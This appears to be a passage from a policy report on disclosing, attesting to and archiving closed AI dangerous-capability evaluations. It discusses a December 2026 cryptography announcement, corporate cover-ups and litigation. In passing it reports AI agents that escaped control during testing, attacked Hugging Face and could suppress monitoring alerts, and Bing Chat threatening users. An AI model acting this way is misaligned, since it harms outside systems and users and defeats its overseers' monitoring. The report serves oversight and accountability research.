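These reports are also very long, and the dangerous-capabilities section of the GPT-6 Astra card starts on page 71. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the later card within four days of its release, but skipped many parts that a company needs to include in case something goes wrong but that contain no surprises. Most readers will read less than that. Guidance from UK AISI recommends describing each evaluation separately and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. A one-page entry for each test at the front of the report would do both, and developers could leave the other details where they are.

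### What an attestation should contain

STREAM's rule on hazardous details depends on the quality of the third party's statement. A developer might claim full marks with the statement "We have reviewed the developer's evaluation materials", whether three experts spent a month regrading transcripts or an official skimmed a slide presentation.

For the invented virology test, a useful attestation might read: "We randomly selected 40 of the 760 answers marked wrong, regraded them, and agreed with every mark. We read 37 of the 40 agent transcripts. The developer did not show us the other three. We did not rerun the test. The developer checked this statement for hazardous information and removed nothing." This contains no biology, but the public can see from it how strong the check was and what it did not cover.

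The attesting party should also disclose who paid it, how long it had, and whether it could have published an unfavourable statement. If the developer has published a hash of the record, the attesting party should quote it in the statement so that nobody can later attach the same statement to different files. Reed and colleagues suggest that, for elicitation, a third party should go further and publicly confirm that the developer followed best practice. This is worth more than confirmation that the developer handed over a description of its methods, because the third party has to commit to a judgement.

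Developers may struggle to find anyone willing to sign a statement vouching for a closed record. An institute that does so risks its reputation on material it can't show in its own defence. It may therefore prefer narrow, factual statements, which are also easier for readers to interpret.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to describe a closed result under wide public attention. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. In their joint statement, the agencies judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), in a separate notice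 the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the seemingly mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply.

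On Saturday Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement of five paragraphs. Measured against the minimum public entry, it has several gaps.

| Item | What the companies published |
|---|---|
| What they tested | The ability of unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography |
| When | "In recent months"; exact timelines withheld |
| Model version | Not named |
| Kind of method | Withheld |
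| Result | Mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet; no immediate threat to the public; US post-quantum standards unaffected |
| What is withheld, and why | Methods and exact timelines, with no explicit reason; the algorithms, without comment |
| Who has seen it | The US government |
| Next review | None given |

Neither the companies nor the government revealed whether the discoveries merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the affected algorithms completely, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) points out. This is the most serious gap, because "no immediate threat" could describe a small theoretical improvement or a working attack that needs another year of engineering, and banks and hospitals would plan very differently for the two.

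The public could not check any of the mathematics. The main confirmation came from the US agencies, but they had made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", and the companies had consulted the government about what to disclose, so their accounts were not independent. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British confirmation is better evidence because a second government had less reason to protect the companies, but the agency did not explain how it had checked.

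Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also lends the claim some support. But they did not disclose whether they had found the same weaknesses, so outsiders can't treat one discovery as a replication of the other. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was only partly reassuring, because the companies had not published their evidence.

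### What the announcement gave away

Even without naming an algorithm, Anthropic and OpenAI gave capable attackers useful information: the weaknesses exist, they lie in the mathematics rather than in faulty software, and AI models can help find them. Knowing that a hard problem has a solution considerably helps anyone deciding whether to spend a year on it.

Post-quantum standards replace the methods that computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages, so the companies' advice to switch to them suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods and not in the ciphers that scramble the messages themselves. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also published guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. Attackers will surely study that list for hints, though it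 may reflect older policy rather than the discoveries.

The companies probably could not have avoided most of this. Thousands of organisations need to replace their encryption, and nobody could warn them all in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, which other companies would have noticed. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, the announcement shortened defenders' head start only a little and gave them a reason to use the time they had left.

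The companies could still have published more without making an attack easier. They could have given a date for their next update and explained why they were withholding the algorithms. They could also have published a hash of each written result, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that people could later verify what the companies had known by 5 December. A rough statement of severity would have been more valuable but riskier. Saying that the best attack remained far beyond any existing computer, if true, would have calmed people considerably, but attackers would also have learned how much work was left.

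A more direct proof would be to solve a problem set by an outsider, such as recovering a key that a university had generated for the purpose. This would demonstrate a working attack without revealing the method. But it would identify the vulnerable algorithm, and it would not work if the weakness is still only theoretical.

### When partial disclosure does harm

One objection to public entries is that partial disclosure can be worse than silence, and the events of that week support this to some extent. CyberScoop describes people filling an information vacuum with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Several of those people would have been calmer if they had heard nothing.

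Yet much of the trouble came from poor coordination. Two official notices on the same day differed in tone, and the companies waited three days to clarify that the discoveries had nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers. A single agreed statement on Wednesday, including the information released on Saturday, would probably have prevented some of the alarm. Developers who expect to announce dangerous results should agree on the wording with the relevant agencies beforehand and state plainly what is unaffected.

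Partial disclosure can also give false reassurance. A developer can publish a true score from an easy version of a test, or an attestation that covers only the least worrying transcripts. Having to fill in every field makes this harder, because the developer would have to state falsely that it had withheld nothing, and in California a false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty. The fields don't help much when a developer honestly reports a test that was too easy, because only someone who can examine the questions can find that out.

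The danger of attracting attackers deserves more weight when the public does not need to act. The cryptography announcement called for urgent action from strangers, who could not have acted without being told. Most biology evaluations require no action from the public, so publishing a striking result has less benefit and there is more reason to keep the entry vague about the subject.

Even a vague entry can give something away if developers publish one only when they have something to hide. If a company that normally publishes full results one month writes "details withheld" instead, attackers learn that the model probably did something remarkable, and roughly when. Developers can avoid this by publishing an entry for every evaluation, including those with unremarkable results, with the same fields and on a fixed schedule. If a company routinely withholds some transcripts from nearly every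 biology test, attackers learn very little when it does so again. A result that defenders must act on quickly can't wait for the schedule, so a few announcements will always stand out.

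## Where the assumptions of open science fail at an AI developer

The reliability of a public entry for a closed record depends on the company's reasons for filling it in honestly. University researchers have many such reasons, and the rules on research data could mostly rely on them. The rules also rest on assumptions about the data, such as that removing names makes it harmless. At least six of the rules' assumptions about researchers and data are false or doubtful at an AI developer.

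### A keeper with money at stake

Most academic researchers gain little by hiding a bad result. A biologist whose experiment fails may lose a good paper but usually keeps the same salary, and a rival who exposes a hidden error gets credit for it. Some researchers still hide bad results, particularly when a company pays for the work, as in Study 329. An AI developer can gain a great deal by hiding a bad evaluation result, because that result may delay a product on which its revenue depends.

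McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck and the carmaker Volkswagen among their examples of companies that misled people about safety. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial published the next year, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that this was because naproxen protected the heart. In 2004, another Merck trial compared Vioxx with a placebo and found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx, and the company withdrew the drug. Patients sued, and their lawyers obtained an internal memo from July 2000. It showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about three more heart attacks in the first trial months before publication, but the article omitted them.

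A new trial revealed the danger of Vioxx, and the old records showed who had known about the missing cases and when. The memo did not help patients until a court could demand it.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measured emissions many times above the legal limit. American regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year before it admitted the cheating. Outsiders discovered the cheating without internal documents. Those documents mattered more to the prosecutors, and staff evidently knew this, because dozens of them deleted thousands of files when they heard that an order to preserve evidence was coming. The company later recovered many of the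 files, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice.

In both cases, new measurements revealed the problem and archived records helped establish blame, so neither supports relying on a company's archive to warn the public. An AI developer therefore needs both a good archive and outside testers who have some independence from the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. These measures would make auditors more trustworthy, but they would still be reading records produced by a company with a stake in the result.

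### When closure is no longer an exception

Most research data would harm nobody if published, so a university can consider each request for secrecy individually, as the Concordat requires. In the invented virology test, the developer publishes a few sample questions and withholds 200 questions and 40 transcripts. It can defend each decision, but the public sees almost nothing. A reviewer who has to write 240 justifications will also start copying and pasting them, which amounts to the blanket rule that the Concordat forbids.

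A company that routinely withholds dangerous records may find it easy to withhold embarrassing ones too. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Misuse risk can hardly explain this, since knowing why a chatbot threatened its users would not help a terrorist.

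A developer could partly restore openness by building a second version of each hazardous test, with the same format, grading software and settings but with questions about harmless organisms. The developer would publish this version in full, with every transcript and grade. Outsiders could then discover, for example, that the software rejects correct answers in unusual wording, and the developer could check the hazardous test for the same fault.

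The twin would not show whether the dangerous questions are well chosen, or whether a model that does badly on harmless viruses also does badly on harmful ones. Its questions would soon enter training data, so the developer would have to write new ones for each major model. Still, outsiders could examine one complete record, which is more useful than seeing small pieces of many records.

### Enforcement without funders or journals

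A funder can refuse the next grant to a researcher who ignores a data management plan, and a journal can reject the paper. These threats have limited force, since most authors who had promised to share data on request ignored the request. An AI developer faces neither threat. Its model reports often resemble scientific papers, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, but no editor can send one back for more detail.

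Large customers could take over some of this role. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the AI developers they buy from to be audited, particularly for health and defence, and to carry insurance for AI risks. They also propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American listed companies. Government purchasing seems the most promising of these, because an agency can make complete records a condition of sale without waiting for a new law. However, an agency that badly wants a model may waive the condition, and insurers have little experience of catastrophic AI losses to help them set a price.

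For now, much of the enforcement in the United States falls to state attorneys general using general consumer law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026, making many of the same claims that states had brought against Meta. California's suit of 16 November bears much more directly on evaluation records, because it concerns the cybersecurity tests during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

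Before suing OpenAI, California subpoenaed it for information, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced at the end of September. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the department alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents during testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

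OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet tested either account. But if the state is right, even an official with subpoena power obtained little in about seven weeks beyond what anyone could read online.

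The possible penalties are hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a small amount for OpenAI. If it counted every customer OpenAI had misled, the total could be enormous. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, which would probably matter more than the fine.

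### The incentive not to record

Courts need evidence to enforce good conduct, and much of the evidence against a developer comes from the developer. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on similar grounds in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and the many other incidents that developers were reportedly investigating, and a developer would have had less to investigate if it had deleted its logs.

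If such a case goes ahead, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery can be extensive. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce two collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, with users' identities removed, along with the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, according to the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). After an attack, lawyers' obvious requests would include a transcript of a model designing a pathogen and a message from an employee who had objected to the model's release.

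Such documents are powerful evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI liability, calls it well established in product liability law that internal safety reports are admissible to prove what a company knew or could foresee. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore expects fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks they do not yet understand well. Ramakrishnan broadly supports holding developers liable for negligence, but concludes that liability alone is in some respects "perverse", because society relies on the same companies to discover the risks. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that if the law does not require developers to document dangers, it rewards those who avoid writing them down.

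Meta's recent trials give AI developers reason to worry that their internal research could be used against them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million to a woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over addictive features, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect minors and misleading the public (Harvard Gazette, 2026). A CNBC article quoted by the copyright blogger Currier describes how Meta's internal research became a liability in these trials. According to the article, Meta had begun restricting its research teams some years earlier, after its employee Frances Haugen became a whistleblower. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired many researchers to study the effects of their own products.

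Meta's lawyers had also tried to limit what the research contained. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge reviewed four documents in which Meta researchers passed on legal advice. The court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes how lawyers had advised them to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work on teenagers because it could be used against the company. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought this advice to obscure its liability, so lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect the documents. The judge did not find that Meta had committed fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

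Other courts have ruled more favorably for Meta. A federal judge in California declined to apply the same exception to certain research documents (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, January 2026). In June, a federal magistrate judge also kept employees' messages with lawyers confidential, but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a slide deck that the lawyers had wanted to change (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In July, however, the appeals court in Washington let the October order stand, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta.

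So a developer's lawyers could shape an evaluation report, and only some courts would let them keep their advice secret. The ruling on the slide deck suggests that the archive should automatically save every draft of an evaluation report. Someone checking the report later could then see that a sentence about danger had been deleted, even without learning who had advised deleting it.

Staff can also avoid the archive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI accused Elon Musk's xAI of telling employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages. The allegation comes from a rival in a commercial dispute, but any team could use such tools to discuss a worrying test without leaving a record.

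An invented example shows how large the incentive not to keep records might be. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that leads to a $200 million lawsuit. The developer has an 80% chance of losing the suit if a record shows that its staff had seen the danger, and a 30% chance if no record does. Keeping the record then raises the developer's expected cost by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.3) × $200 million, or $5 million. If a regulator would discover a missing record one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million for keeping the record to cost less.

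SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be far too small, even if it applied to lost test records. The $10 million penalty for a first violation in New York's original RAISE Act, which legislators replaced before it took effect, would also have been too small. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be large enough for any company with turnover above about $1.7 billion, but the EU Code does not clearly require developers to keep full transcripts.

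The calculation overstates the incentive for a careful company. A developer that finds a danger and fixes it will want the record as proof. Skipping the test is also risky because, as *Operational Agency* notes, courts have treated sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

The best remedy is a legal duty to record, because it stops the company from choosing whether to keep records. Legislators could pair it with a narrow protection for candid internal discussion. American patient safety law offers a model. It keeps certain analyses that hospitals prepare for outside safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but it does not protect the patients' original medical records. A similar law for AI would leave transcripts and grades available to courts, while letting a company share frank internal debate about what they meant with a regulator without that debate becoming evidence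 in a private lawsuit.

This would still disadvantage injured people. A memo like Merck's might count as internal debate, and patients' lawyers would then never have seen it. Broader protections would disadvantage them more. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, calls it risky to shield AI companies from liability while the size of the dangers and the effectiveness of precautions are both uncertain. Any protection should therefore lapse if the company misled the regulator or released the model against its own published rules.

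### Employees who know what the records contain

An employee who helped run a test can tell a regulator that a transcript exists or that it has been deleted. Whistleblower protection is therefore the most direct answer to secret deletion, and the law on it is stronger than the law on keeping records.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, describes how SB 53 protects California-based employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. They may report evidence of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

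California law also protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of a statute, including a developer's false statement about catastrophic risk or breach of its own safety framework. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against staff who take such information to the authorities. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for reports.

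These protections have gaps for disclosures about evaluation records. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators among those to whom employees may report. An employee who told METR too much, as OpenAI reportedly accused a dismissed researcher of doing, would probably not be protected by that provision alone. A tester who thinks a threshold decision was an honest mistake may also lack evidence of a specific danger or a broken law. Testers who work in London or New York may not be covered by the California law at all.

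Haugen took copies of internal documents with her, but an employee who walked out with a pathogen design would create the danger that the archive is meant to prevent. The employee could more safely give the regulator the record's ID number and, if the developer has published it, the record's hash. The regulator can then demand that exact file, and if the developer cannot produce it, a published hash at least proves that something is missing. Every employee who works on evaluations should know these numbers and be allowed to pass them on.

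Whistleblowing is still a last resort. The whistleblower has to risk their career, and the company may respond by letting fewer employees see the evidence, much as Meta reportedly restricted its researchers after Haugen's disclosures. A developer that restricts access to dangerous records for good security reasons also reduces the number of possible whistleblowers. If only two or three people can open the most sensitive store, an anonymous whistleblower would be easy to identify.

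### Findings that anonymising cannot make safe

Medical data are usually dangerous because they can be traced to a patient. American health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, that a hospital can remove from a record before sharing it. Removing them often protects the patient while preserving most of the scientific value, but it does not always work, as the DNA averages in dbGaP showed. The patient can also consent to the remaining risk.

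Removing a list of identifiers, as is done with patient records, would not make a working pathogen design safe to share, because the design itself is dangerous and is also what an expert needs to grade. If the developer blacks out the organism, the quantities and the steps, nobody can judge what remains. The developer cannot rely on consent either, because the possible victims are strangers, who cannot give it. Delaying release also helps less, since a patient's secrets usually matter less after the patient's death, while a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely.

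The methods testers use to obtain a result can be hazardous too. Better elicitation makes a test more informative, but it also makes the test's record more dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that rivals share an interest in some research on assessing dangerous capabilities and could cooperate on it, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

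Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because even possessing a model's answer may be a crime. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that someone who obtained nuclear secrets by prompting a model could face criminal penalties, although the legal questions are new. A company might therefore hesitate to report such a result to the government, since the report would be evidence that it held the secret. The paper proposes a government coordinator to build the legal and technical means for such reports.

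Nobody can redact this material enough to make it safe to share openly, so the alternative is to choose who reads it. Government laboratories with cleared staff could run the nuclear tests and hold the records themselves, giving the developer only the result it needs for its decision. For biology, an appointed expert can examine the full design in a secure room. The drawback is that the public has to trust a few people. Thousands of strangers can look for mistakes in anonymised data, whereas a closed pathogen design may get three readers, who could all overlook the same mistake.

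### A model that only its developer can test

Even when scientists keep their data to themselves, others can often repeat the work with new patients or samples. A false result may last for years, but eventually somebody else gets a different answer. Volkswagen's fraud failed because researchers needed only the cars and some equipment to measure the emissions themselves.

An AI developer's customers get a version of the model with safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that others may be unable to repeat every result, even from a highly detailed report, because the developer may have tested a private version. An outsider who tests the public version and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about the capability the developer measured.

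The EU Code addresses part of this. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories should have independent evaluators test their new models, and adequate access may include a version with minimal safeguards where security allows. But a signatory need not use an outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That exemption is sensible for small updates, but a developer could classify a model this way partly on the basis of its own closed tests.

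An easier addition would be to run every closed test on an open-weight reference model as well. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, and a skilled user can remove its refusals. In the invented test, the developer might report that its own model scored 62% and the reference model 41%. Registered researchers could give the reference model the 150 questions they are allowed to see, and appointed evaluators could run all 200. If the evaluators got 55% instead of 41%, they would know that something was wrong with the developer's grader, prompts or settings, without needing access to its secret model.

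Agreement on the reference model would not prove that the 62% score is correct, since the developer might have used better prompts on one model than on the other or misreported the score. The comparison would still catch many honest mistakes, and a dishonest developer would have to falsify its results more carefully.

### Release decisions that come within weeks

Data archives were built for fields that move slowly. A climatologist may want temperature readings from a century ago, and Study 329 was worth correcting 14 years after publication because doctors still prescribed the drugs. An AI developer may decide within weeks of testing a model whether to release it. McCaslin and colleagues note that many reports come out on aggressive commercial schedules, and that intense time pressure on testing and review makes errors more likely.

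Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour changes. They recommend combining periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly and a new review after a major release or serious incident.

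So some checking of evaluation records has to happen before a model is released. An outside expert can regrade 40 random answers in a day or two, so a developer could schedule this without much delay. It should allow much longer before publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. With a hosted model, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model if a later check finds a problem.

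A two-day check will be shallow, and the pressure to release will be strongest when the result is close to the threshold. Slower checks are therefore still useful, even for a model that no longer exists. If a developer uses the same test for six models in a row and an outsider finds a grading fault after the third, the correction still protects the decisions about the last three. The old record also shows whether the company's confident judgements are usually right, which helps people decide whether to trust the next one.

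### Three positions

People who accept all these difficulties can still draw very different conclusions from them.

The best argument for publishing far more is that danger explains only a small part of the current secrecy, since developers often leave out harmless details too. McCaslin and colleagues point to the tobacco and asbestos industries, which publicly defended their products with flawed research or despite contrary internal findings. Casper and colleagues add that industries facing regulation have often called for more evidence as a way to delay it. A company that holds most of the evidence is especially well placed to do this. Publication also reaches experts whom nobody would have thought to invite, and it does not depend on a company's goodwill.

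This argument is right about most of the record but much weaker for transcripts of successful attacks, where a mistaken release can't be undone and may kill people who had no say. Publishing more would also give lawyers more material, so developers might write less down unless they had a duty to record.

Brundage and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping records and restricting access to them. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms, and the public benefits from the auditors' conclusions without reading the accounts. An expert with the full transcript can also learn more than the public could from a redacted one. The weakness is that the company still influences who gets access, for how long, and what they may say afterwards. The level of auditing that could rule out serious deception doesn't exist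 yet, so for now the public would have to trust an unfinished system.

The third position is to record less of the most dangerous material. Nobody can steal or subpoena a file that was never saved, and an archive of working weapon designs may help an attacker more than the hundredth design helps someone checking the evaluation. Testers could have three experts grade each dangerous output on screen and save only the grades. If each expert misjudged one output in ten, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). Experts trained in the same field will share some mistakes, so the actual error rate would be higher.

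Recording less serves a company's legal interests as well as its security. The company could use the label "too dangerous to keep" to justify discarding not only a weapon design but also a transcript proving that it ignored a warning. Someone outside the company should therefore approve the rule for handling such outputs before the test begins.

The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has measured well, such as how often archives leak, how much a transcript helps an attacker who already has other models, and how often evaluators stay quiet to keep their access. On present evidence, restricted access is the best default for hazardous transcripts and test items. Developers should publish the settings, methods and reasoning, and should leave unrecorded only the outputs that could be used as weapons with almost no changes.
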